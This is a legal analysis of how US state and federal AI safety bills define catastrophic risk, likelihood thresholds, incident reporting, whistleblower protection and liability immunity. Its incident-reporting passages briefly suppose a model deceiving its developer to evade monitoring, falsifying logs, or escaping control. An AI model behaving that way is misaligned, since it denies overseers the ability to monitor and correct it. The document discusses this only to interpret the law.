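Suppose a man with no scientific training wants to make a chemical weapon. All the information he needs is public but scattered across 40 documents, including old journal articles, patents and a doctoral thesis. The documents use different names for the same things, and some contain mistakes. Over two months, a frontier model finds the documents, resolves their contradictions and explains them to him. He releases the weapon in a crowded building, and 60 people die. The man could not have done this work without the model, though a specialist could have.

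Under SB 1047's early test, the state would argue that the attack would have been far more difficult, and in fact impossible, for this man without the model. The developer would reply that the test concerned how difficult the harm was to cause in general, not for one unusually ignorant attacker, and that any competent chemist could have caused it. The state has the better argument, because the developer's reading would have excluded one of the main dangers that worried the bill's supporters, that models might give untrained people the abilities of experts. The developer's position would be stronger if a smaller model, below the bill's threshold, could have helped the man nearly as well.

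**The June 2024 draft** is the most favorable to the developer. The model plainly enabled the attack, but every fact in its answers was "otherwise publicly accessible", and the draft's exclusion sets no limit on who could find or understand the information. The state would have to argue that the combination was itself new information, since no public document contained the corrected and complete method. That is a good description of what the model added, but a court might hesitate to read it into such a short exclusion.

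Under the final text of SB 1047, the state would probably win, because an ordinary person could not reasonably have collected and understood the 40 documents. The developer could argue that "accessible" means only that a person can obtain a document, and that anyone with an internet connection could download these. It could also argue that Calvin's explanation, which describes a very similar case, is one sponsor's opinion and not the legislature's. But the words "by an ordinary person" add little if they cover everything online, and the committee's history of narrowing the exclusion supports the state.

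The attack falls outside the original RAISE Act's definition of critical harm because it killed fewer than 100 people. If 120 had died, the developer could not have defended itself by showing that the documents were public, because the act had no exclusion for public information. It would have relied instead on the rule about human attackers. The model was very likely a substantial factor, so the dispute would be over what the company knew and could have done. If its tests had shown that the model could guide a novice through such work, and its monitoring system had flagged the man's questions, the state would have a strong case. If he had used several accounts and his questions looked like a chemistry student's, the company could argue that no reasonable measure would have stopped him.

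Under SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, the man's use of the weapon does not take the case outside the definition, and the model clearly contributed to the harm. The developer would concentrate on the exclusion, matching each answer in the conversation to a passage in one of the documents and arguing that all the information was publicly accessible in a similar form. The state would answer that the exclusion requires "a source" with the information in that form, and no single source had it. The developer could point out that California's codes generally treat the singular as including the plural, so 40 sources might qualify. Even so, the state would probably win, because 40 contradictory documents are not very similar in form to one clear explanation.

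The transcript could change this result. If the model had mostly returned links and long quotations, it would have done little more than a search engine, and the exclusion would fit well. A more realistic transcript might contain 900 answers, of which 850 closely follow public documents and 50 correct errors or explain how the documents fit together. It would be best to set aside the 850 and consider whether the other 50 contributed materially to the deaths. They did contribute materially if the weapon would have failed without those corrections.

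## How likely a disaster must be before the law applies

Almost any capable model could conceivably contribute to a disaster that kills more than 50 people. If every conceivable disaster counted, these laws would treat all frontier models alike, so each text also has a test of likelihood. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act restricted models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, while SB 53 and its followers apply to a "foreseeable and material risk". None gives a probability. Judges have interpreted all of these words in older areas of law, but the words may mean something different in a statute on AI.

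### Unreasonable risk

The final text of California's SB 1047 required a developer to assess before release whether its model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, which is close to asking whether a disaster was possible. The bill banned release only if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide sympathetic to the bill, defines unreasonable risk as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This definition is circular, but the guide also points to tort law, which already makes people liable for foreseeable harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

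The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He wrote that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). On this test, an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

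B < P × L

Suppose a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. If a court values each life at $10 million, the loss would be $100 billion and the expected loss $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the danger would then be worth up to $50 million a year, and a developer that refused to spend $5 million on it would be taking an unreasonable risk. Because the formula has no minimum probability, this is true even though the attack will probably never happen.

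The negligence test fits a ban on release less well. The precaution is then to keep the model off the market, and the burden is everything the company and the public lose as a result. If the model is worth $5 billion a year and the developer has already adopted every safeguard worth its cost, an expected loss of $100 million might not make the release unreasonable. Negligence law could therefore have allowed a release with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people, which would have alarmed many of the bill's supporters.

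New York's courts would have been fairly comfortable with Hand's approach. In *Basso v. Miller* (1976), the state's highest court held that reasonable care depends on the likelihood of injury, its seriousness and the burden of avoiding it. California judges usually tell juries only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and juries there can react badly to explicit calculations. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto's fuel system, partly because the company had weighed lives against the cost of a safer design. A developer that wrote out Hand's calculation might therefore create evidence against itself.

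SB 1047 also listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. But the ban on release referred to unreasonable risk, not reasonable care. If the bill was read literally, a developer could have done well on all four and still been barred from releasing its model.

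Until August 2024 the bill required "reasonable assurance" of safety. Calvin explained that legislators changed this to "reasonable care" because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* pointed out that the earlier wording expressly ruled out any need for full or practical certainty, although opponents had complained that developers would have to prove that no use of a model could be catastrophic.

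*California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk* raises a better objection, that a future jury may disagree with a developer about what was reasonable. Carmakers and hospitals face the same uncertainty, but they can consult a century of decisions about their own fields. An article on JD Supra predicted that regulators or courts would settle the meaning of "unreasonable risk" in New York's original act, but the legislature replaced the act before either could.

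### Foreseeable and material risk

In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, the section on definitions explains neither "foreseeable" nor "material".

In tort law, a harm can be foreseeable without being probable. In 1974, Charles Bigbee saw a drunk driver's car coming towards the telephone booth he was in, but the door jammed when he tried to leave. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), the California Supreme Court let him take the companies responsible for the booth to trial. It held that a harm need only be "likely enough in the setting of modern life" for a thoughtful person to take account of it. By that standard, terrorists' use of a chatbot is foreseeable to any frontier developer, since the industry has discussed the danger for years. The word "foreseeable" mainly excludes dangers that nobody had good reason to consider, so most disputes would be about "material".

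Securities law offers one meaning of "material." In 1977 and 1978, a company called Basic publicly denied that it was discussing a merger when it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger was announced sued. The company argued that merger talks were not material until the two sides had agreed on a price and structure. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of a possible event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A merger matters so much to a small company that even uncertain talks can be material.

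Medical law also uses the phrase "material risk". Jerry Canterbury ended up partly paralysed after a back operation in 1959. His surgeon had not told him about the risk of paralysis, which the surgeon put at about 1%. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find that the surgeon should have disclosed it. The court reasoned that even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be significant to a patient.

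Both cases suggest that a remote risk is material if the harm is bad enough. They are also about disclosure, which is most of what SB 53 requires. But investors and patients have decisions to make, so a court can ask whether the information would have mattered to those decisions. SB 53 doesn't specify whose decision a catastrophic risk must matter to. The sentence that requires a "material" risk also uses "materially contribute", where "materially" probably means "more than trivially". A court that gave "material" the same meaning in both places might require only that a risk not be trivial.

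A developer could also argue that the severity threshold already accounts for magnitude, so "material" should refer only to probability. The state would answer that the threshold treats 51 deaths and 10,000 deaths alike, and that only the word "material" in the definition lets a court distinguish them. The state's reading seems better, because legislators were worried about biological attacks, which are unlikely but could cause enormous harm, and one of the act's findings calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

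Benefits probably matter less under SB 53 than under SB 1047. A risk can be reasonable under SB 1047 because the model is very useful and the remaining danger would be expensive to remove, but the same risk is still foreseeable and material, which is the test in SB 53. This makes sense in a disclosure law, because the public may want to know about a danger even if it is worth accepting.

SB 53 also sets no period for measuring the risk. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance becomes roughly 1 in 100 over ten years, and a developer that lets anyone download its model's weights cannot later withdraw them. It is also unclear whether a developer should add up the chances of different disasters. If ten unrelated scenarios each have a 1-in-2,000 chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 1 in 200.

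### Two models that change places

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Ranking two models by expected harm can give the opposite order from ranking them by probability alone.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Deaths if it happens | 10,000 | 60 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 6 |
| Covered if the law requires at least a 1% yearly chance | No | Yes |
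| Covered if the law requires at least 8 expected deaths a year | Yes | No |
| Most that removing the risk is worth each year, at $10 million a life | $100 million | $60 million |

Model B is a hundred times as likely as Model A to cause a disaster, but Model A has the higher expected death toll. Model B has about a 65% chance of causing a disaster within ten years, while Model A would probably run for a century without causing one.

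A test based only on probability would ignore the worst disasters because they are rare, so expected harm seems the better guide in principle. But expected harm is much easier to get wrong. If the true chance of Model A's disaster is 1 in 10,000, its expected toll falls from 10 deaths a year to 1, well below Model B's. Experts could easily disagree tenfold about the chance of an attack that has never happened.

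Expected harm also can't replace the single-incident rule. A third model that caused 20 separate accidents a year, each killing one person, would have twice Model A's expected toll, but SB 53 would not cover it.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other regulators have set numerical limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collected examples at a time when AI companies did not appear to have such limits. Under American aviation guidance from 1988, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

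Between two such limits, many regulators require operators to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators must keep making improvements until the cost of a further one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This test resembles Hand's formula but deliberately favours safety.

Many regulators also set separate "societal" limits for accidents that kill many people at once, which vary widely. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. Under Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations, the figure is 1 in a billion. Koessler and her co-authors found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically compared costs and benefits.

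Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Model A's risk would be five times that limit and Model B's 500 times. California's legislators used nearly the same number of victims in SB 53 but did not specify a frequency.

Legislators had some reason not to set a numerical limit. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails, but there is little data on disasters involving AI. Koessler and colleagues also warned that a numerical limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They recommended that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs more safeguards. They advised against basing such decisions on risk estimates alone until the estimates improve.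 They thought regulators ultimately had the most legitimacy to choose the limits.

A probability limit must also specify which risks it covers. American regulators once capped each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) at 30 in a million, then replaced the three caps with a combined one of 100 in a million. The new figure looks more than three times as lenient, but the permitted risk hardly changed because the old caps added up to 90 in a million. If California added a probability to SB 53, it would have to decide whether the figure applied to each scenario separately or to all of them combined.

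### An attempt to calculate expected harm

In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed common minimum thresholds for AI companies, which currently define dangerous capabilities in different ways. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

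The researchers follow a six-step method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. They first define scenarios (who attacks whom, and how) and then model the stages of each attack. Next, they estimate the harm without AI, choose test results that can indicate how dangerous a model is, and estimate how much the model helps attackers. Finally, they combine the results into a total.

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year on large companies without AI. They estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, would add 5,000 attempts a year, of which 60% would succeed, costing $4 million each, or $12 billion in total. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 tries.

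The estimated harm across ten types of attack totals $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through an ordinary online service. The researchers compare this with a $1 billion benchmark taken from SB 53 and the RAISE Act. To get below that benchmark, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. Restricting the model to vetted customers would reduce the estimated harm to $320 million a year, while publishing its weights would double it to $135.8 billion.

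The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are uncertain. They chose most of the inputs themselves, including the figures for how well each type of release keeps attackers out. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders, though about 73% of the total comes from phishing and other fairly simple crimes, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. Their only strong claim is that public access exceeds the $1 billion benchmark across the whole range of starting estimates.

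That claim is less informative than it sounds, because by their own calculation a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year. The benchmark therefore barely distinguishes the most dangerous models from weaker ones. They sensibly base their proposed trigger on the simulation instead. A developer would need extra safeguards once its model, given a fixed computing budget and number of trials, completed the attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. This means that the lower end of a confidence interval for the rate must exceed zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough.

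The comparison with SB 53 is also inexact. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their total adds up many small crimes over a year, whereas the statute counts property losses from a single incident. They don't address a larger difference. They measure how AI helps human attackers, but SB 53's list covers cyberattacks only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so much of the $67.9 billion may fall outside the law.

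For biological weapons, they divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. They could not set a threshold because there are almost no sophisticated modern attacks to learn from, no validated test covers the whole process, and nobody has published suitable expert estimates for each stage. They argue that any future threshold should depend on progress at the hardest stages, such as obtaining materials and delivering the weapon, because help with planning achieves little if the rest remains nearly impossible.

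This doesn't fit well with their formula. If a model raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 20% to 80%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds quadruples, and so does the expected harm, however hard the other stages are. The chance may still be tiny, but a tiny chance of a pandemic can matter a great deal under an expected-harm test. Their intended threshold also concerns attacks far larger than SB 53's minimum, so it could miss a model that might help someone kill 60 people.

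### New York's bill on "unreasonable levels" of risk

A bill in New York would combine the older and newer tests. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who also sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced S10456 on May 15, 2026. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require the state office that implements the RAISE Act to set minimum standards for large developers' safety frameworks by July 1, 2028. The standards would have to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would consult developers, academics, civil society groups and the attorney general, and review the rules every year.

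The phrase could work much like the two limits in British nuclear regulation, although it looks repetitive because a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material one. Developers could ignore trivial risks. They would have to disclose and manage material ones, as the RAISE Act already requires, and the minimum standards would have to prevent unreasonable ones. The office could also define "unreasonable" before a disaster, perhaps with a probability or a limit on expected harm, but the bill does not require it to choose a number.

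The office can already adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. S10456 would add a deadline and a clear instruction to regulate the substance of the frameworks. Governor Hochul has also shown some interest in going further, saying in September 2026 that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

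In June 2026 the bill was in the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, according to *Senate Bill S10456* (New York State Senate, 2026). New York's two-year legislative session ends in December, so if lawmakers don't pass the bill by then, Gounardes will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

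## Duties, immunities and government powers that depend on the definition

The cyberattack on hospitals in the earlier example falls outside SB 53's list because a criminal carried it out himself, following a model's instructions. If legislators added expert-level help with cyberattacks to each law's definition, the effects would differ. Under New York's original RAISE Act, the change could have barred a developer from releasing its best model. Under SB 53, the developer would have to do more testing and publish more. Under Illinois's SB 3444, the developer would benefit because the hospitals could no longer sue it for mere carelessness.

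| Use of the definition | Where | Effect of a broader definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | SB 1047, original RAISE Act | More models that a developer may not release |
| Safety frameworks and honest statements | SB 53 and the laws modelled on it | More dangers to assess and describe truthfully |
| Incident reports | SB 53 and the laws modelled on it | More events to report |
| Whistleblower protection | California Labor Code | More warnings that employees can safely give |
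| Immunity from lawsuits | SB 3444 | More disasters for which victims cannot sue |
| Power to suspend a model | Federal proposals of 2026 | More models that the government can stop |

### Bans on release

The release bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act made every listed harm a possible reason to keep a model off the market. The original RAISE Act capped the fine for a first violation at $10 million, far less than a company would lose by withholding a model that earns $5 billion a year.

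Adding hacking to a statute's list of harms could matter a lot to developers, because they can't easily keep a model's hacking abilities from criminals while leaving them available to security teams. If New York's list had included cyberattacks carried out with a model's help, a developer would have had to add safeguards until only a reasonable risk remained, or hold back a model that many customers wanted for legitimate work. The developer could not have been sure beforehand that a court would agree that the remaining risk was reasonable.

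In 2024, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* recommended "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", which meant holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance which precautions they must take. A court would then apply the definition of critical harm to a disaster that had already happened, when it could count the victims. But deterrence works poorly if the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A developer with $2 billion in assets loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $2 billion one.

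### Frameworks and misleading statements

The definition has a milder effect in SB 53. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer chooses its own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If California added assisted cyberattacks to the definition, the developer would have to choose a threshold for them, describe its safeguards and publish a summary of its assessment with each new model, but bad results would not by themselves stop the release.

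A framework becomes binding once a large developer publishes it, because the state can seek up to $1 million for each failure to comply. It is unclear whether this applies to promises that go beyond what the law requires. Suppose a company's framework also commits it to test for election manipulation, and the company skips the tests. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so the company could argue that the election promise was never legally part of it. The state would reply that the company published the whole document as its framework. A cautious lawyer might advise moving the promise to another document or dropping it, so the narrow definition could lead companies to promise less in their frameworks.

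The honesty rule has a similar limit. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone attack a power grid, although its own tests show that the model can guide a hacker through every step. Help with a human-directed attack is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the state would have to show that the statement also misled people about the danger of the model attacking a grid on its own, or that it misrepresented the developer's compliance with its framework. The state could also use consumer protection law, which doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A developer has a defence under SB 53 if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

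SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, although its honesty rule applies to all frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in yearly revenue that lies about a catastrophic risk therefore violates the act but faces no fine under it.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

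1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

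Theft or alteration of a model, or loss of control over one, qualifies if even one person is injured, so a broken wrist might be enough. The list of weapons and crimes does not apply to these cases, so adding assisted cyberattacks to it would not affect them.

The injury requirement still excludes many incidents. The theft of a model's weights injures nobody at first, so it becomes a critical safety incident only when it leads to an injury. That might happen a year later in another country, and the developer may never learn of the connection. Similarly, if a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million of data but injures nobody, the incident is not reportable as a loss of control. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that state laws may be ill-equipped for events like the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face.

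The same requirement that someone has already been hurt weakens California's emergency rule. A developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". If terrorists stole a model's weights and announced that they would use them for an attack next week, nobody would have been hurt yet. Read literally, the theft would therefore not be a critical safety incident, and the 24-hour deadline would not apply. A court would probably try to avoid this result, but the wording is fairly clear. Most developers would presumably alert the police even without a legal duty.

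Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that clearly requires no harm. Lying to a customer is not enough. A model that falsifies its logs during an ordinary coding test might qualify, because that test was not designed to bring out deception. The developer could still argue that the behaviour showed no material increase in catastrophic risk, for example if the model was only hiding a failed calculation.

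#### The circular definition

A developer deciding whether the second kind of incident is reportable must consider both the disaster itself and whether the danger was foreseeable and material before it happened.

If a model killed 500 people in a way that nobody could have anticipated, the developer could argue that it need not report the deaths, because there was no foreseeable risk and therefore no catastrophic risk that could materialise. This argument would not be available if the event also involved stolen weights, loss of control or deception. A court would be reluctant to accept it, since officials would want to know about a new danger more than a familiar one. The court might treat the disaster itself as strong evidence that the risk had been foreseeable. That would be hindsight, but relying on it is forgivable in a reporting law.

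The phrase is also unclear about small harms. Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent that could have killed thousands, but the weapon mostly fails and kills three people. The state could argue that the feared event has happened and that the item requires only "harm" and sets no minimum number of casualties. The developer would answer that the harm it had to foresee was more than 50 casualties, and that this has not materialised. The developer's reading seems more natural, though the state's would produce more useful reports.

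A company that reports an incident under this item comes close to making an admission. The state's reporting form must include the reasons the incident qualifies, so the company is saying that its model posed a foreseeable and material danger. Victims' families would want to use that statement in court. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, but that does not necessarily keep them out of a lawsuit. A company would have another reason to hesitate to report if it had published assessments that the danger was negligible.

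Legislators could avoid most of these problems by defining the disaster separately from the risk. They could then require a report whenever a model causes more than 50 casualties in one of the ways the statute lists, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

### Whistleblowers and smaller models

SB 53 puts a second definition of catastrophic risk in California's Labor Code. It uses the same numerical thresholds and list of causes but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". The developer must still be a frontier developer, but the risk can come from any general-purpose model it makes.

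Suppose a company sells a large frontier model and a cheap one trained with a hundredth of the computing power. A safety researcher there finds that the cheap model, which has weaker safeguards, can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The main part of SB 53 does not require the company to assess that model for catastrophic risk, so the company may not have broken any rule. The researcher can still warn the attorney general, and the law bars the company from retaliating. A researcher who finds the same problem at a firm that makes only small models does not get this protection, because that firm is not a frontier developer.

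The definition matters most when a danger breaks no law. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protects employees who report suspected violations of the law. SB 53 also protects employees who warn that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so a researcher who predicts 60 deaths keeps this protection even if a better estimate would have been 40.

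Whistleblowers are protected only if the danger they report is to health or safety as well as catastrophic. A model that could steal $2 billion on its own poses a catastrophic risk, but the theft might not endanger anyone's health or safety. The billion-dollar threshold may therefore add little protection for whistleblowers, except where the property at risk is something like a dam or a hospital.

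The section covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the definitions also determine who is protected. The Labor Code's version of the first kind of incident includes weight thefts that cause property loss of any amount, so it more clearly covers security staff. A salesperson who sees an alarming test result is not covered and would have to rely on section 1102.5. If the list included assisted cyberattacks, the new protection would also cover safety staff who warn that customers are using a model to plan large attacks.

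If a covered employee shows in court that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### Immunity under SB 3444

By contrast, Illinois SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed on February 4, 2026, uses the definition to limit developers' liability. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms caused by the frontier model" if it did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly and has published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report.

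A developer could also meet the requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. These alternatives presumably replace only the duty to publish, since a promise to follow European rules could hardly excuse recklessness. The whole act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

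Under the bill, a critical harm involves the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes *Wired*'s report that the bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, probably including those of OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The immunity would mainly remove liability for negligence. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out a standard safeguard and its model helps someone carry out a chemical attack. If 99 people die and nobody else is seriously hurt, their families can sue under ordinary law. At $10 million a death, successful claims would cost the company $990 million. If 100 people die, the harm becomes critical and the company owes nothing, provided that it published its documents and was not reckless.

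A lower threshold would therefore protect developers more. If Illinois had used California's figure of more than 50, the families of the 99 would have lost their claims too. A longer list of causes would also protect developers more. The hospital attack probably isn't a critical harm under SB 3444, because a human directed it, so the hospitals could sue the developer for negligence, though they might not win. Adding assisted cyberattacks to the list would remove that claim. An open-ended clause like SB 1047's would also help developers, although industry would normally oppose one.

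A developer would also have to argue opposite positions under the two kinds of law. Under a release ban, it would argue that a concussion is not a serious injury and that its model only slightly helped the attacker. Under SB 3444, it would want to count every concussion and show that its model materially enabled the attack, and would then have to explain why enabling the attack was not reckless.

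Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with state and local governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety and child protection plans and make developers liable for some harms to children.

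Fernandez exaggerated slightly, because a developer would remain liable for smaller disasters and for recklessness. A company that released a model after its own tests showed that novices could use it to make a weapon might well be reckless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, was more accurate when he told Munis that companies would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law often makes companies liable for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case.

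OpenAI's argument has some merit if fear of very large lawsuits would keep useful models off the market. Munis noted that the bill did not provide a way to enforce the safety plan, but the risk of losing immunity would give companies a strong reason to publish one. However, the plan would not need to be good, and a company that negligently failed to follow it could still keep its immunity.

SB 3444 also compares unfavourably with nuclear law. Both single out the largest disasters, but nuclear law does so to make compensation easier. Once the NRC declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, victims no longer have to prove negligence, whereas SB 3444 would require victims of a critical harm to prove something worse than negligence.

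Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told *Wired* that 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as he described it, did not include the bill's conditions, so the poll might understate support for this exemption.

The Senate sent SB 3444 to a subcommittee on AI and social media in February and later moved its committee deadline from March 27 to April 24. Experts told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass. SB 315 was the frontier AI bill that reached Governor Pritzker that summer, and it uses California's definition for its disclosure and audit requirements.

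### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal bill that uses the definition in several ways. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property losses, and most of its list. LegiScan's *US HB9925* recorded the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

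The federal bill adds a "cyber weapon" to the CBRN weapons on the list and drops the phrase "expert-level". It covers any assistance "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing such a weapon. The bill doesn't define a cyber weapon, but code written to disable hospital networks seems a clear example, so the hospital attack would probably fall within the federal definition even though the criminal ran the code himself.

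Under the new wording, a developer might argue that help from a chatbot anyone can use is publicly available by definition. That reading would defeat the purpose of the item, and a court would probably reject it because the bill's exclusion for public information does not cover information that comes only from foundation models.

The bill also removes the injury requirement from two kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model. Developers would have to report a theft of weights by terrorists before anyone was hurt, but they might also have to report an employee who opened a weights file without permission. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so companies could disagree about whether it includes an agent that briefly goes beyond the limits of a test.

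The bill would also require the very largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. All the benefits seem to count, but only harms within the definition do. If a model did $900 million of damage in each of 20 separate incidents a year, none of that $18 billion would count. A narrow definition would therefore make it easier for a model to pass.

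The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

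The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the word "imminent" may add almost nothing, because a catastrophic risk is present as soon as a model creates a foreseeable and material danger, even if no attack is likely for years. On that reading, the secretary could suspend any model that posed a catastrophic risk. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean that the disaster itself is close, because otherwise the drafters would not have needed a separate term. If the sponsors mean that the harm must be impending, they could say so in the bill.

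The definition would also affect state law. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, and the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws it targets. A broader federal definition would probably extend this preemption to more state rules. If Congress added election manipulation, for example, states might lose the power to require reports about it. SB 53 similarly bars California's cities from passing new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

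### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed letting governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

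On October 16, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to members of Congress. The draft was considerably narrower than the June language. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if the risk was "foreseeable and imminent" and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

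| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property losses | The same figures |
| Causes | Help with CBRN or cyber weapons; autonomous cyberattacks and four crimes; evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading the developer's control |
| Timing | "Present or impending" risk | "Foreseeable and imminent" risk |
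| Who decides | The commerce secretary, with a hearing and court review afterward | A federal court, after the Commerce Department petitions it |

Anthropic's draft takes its threshold numbers from California's SB 53 but uses them for a different purpose. Under SB 53, a company need not publish a danger below the threshold, while under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not ask a court to stop it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently weren't a problem. It also reported that no other federal agency could suspend a model, so none could suspend one over a danger below the threshold.

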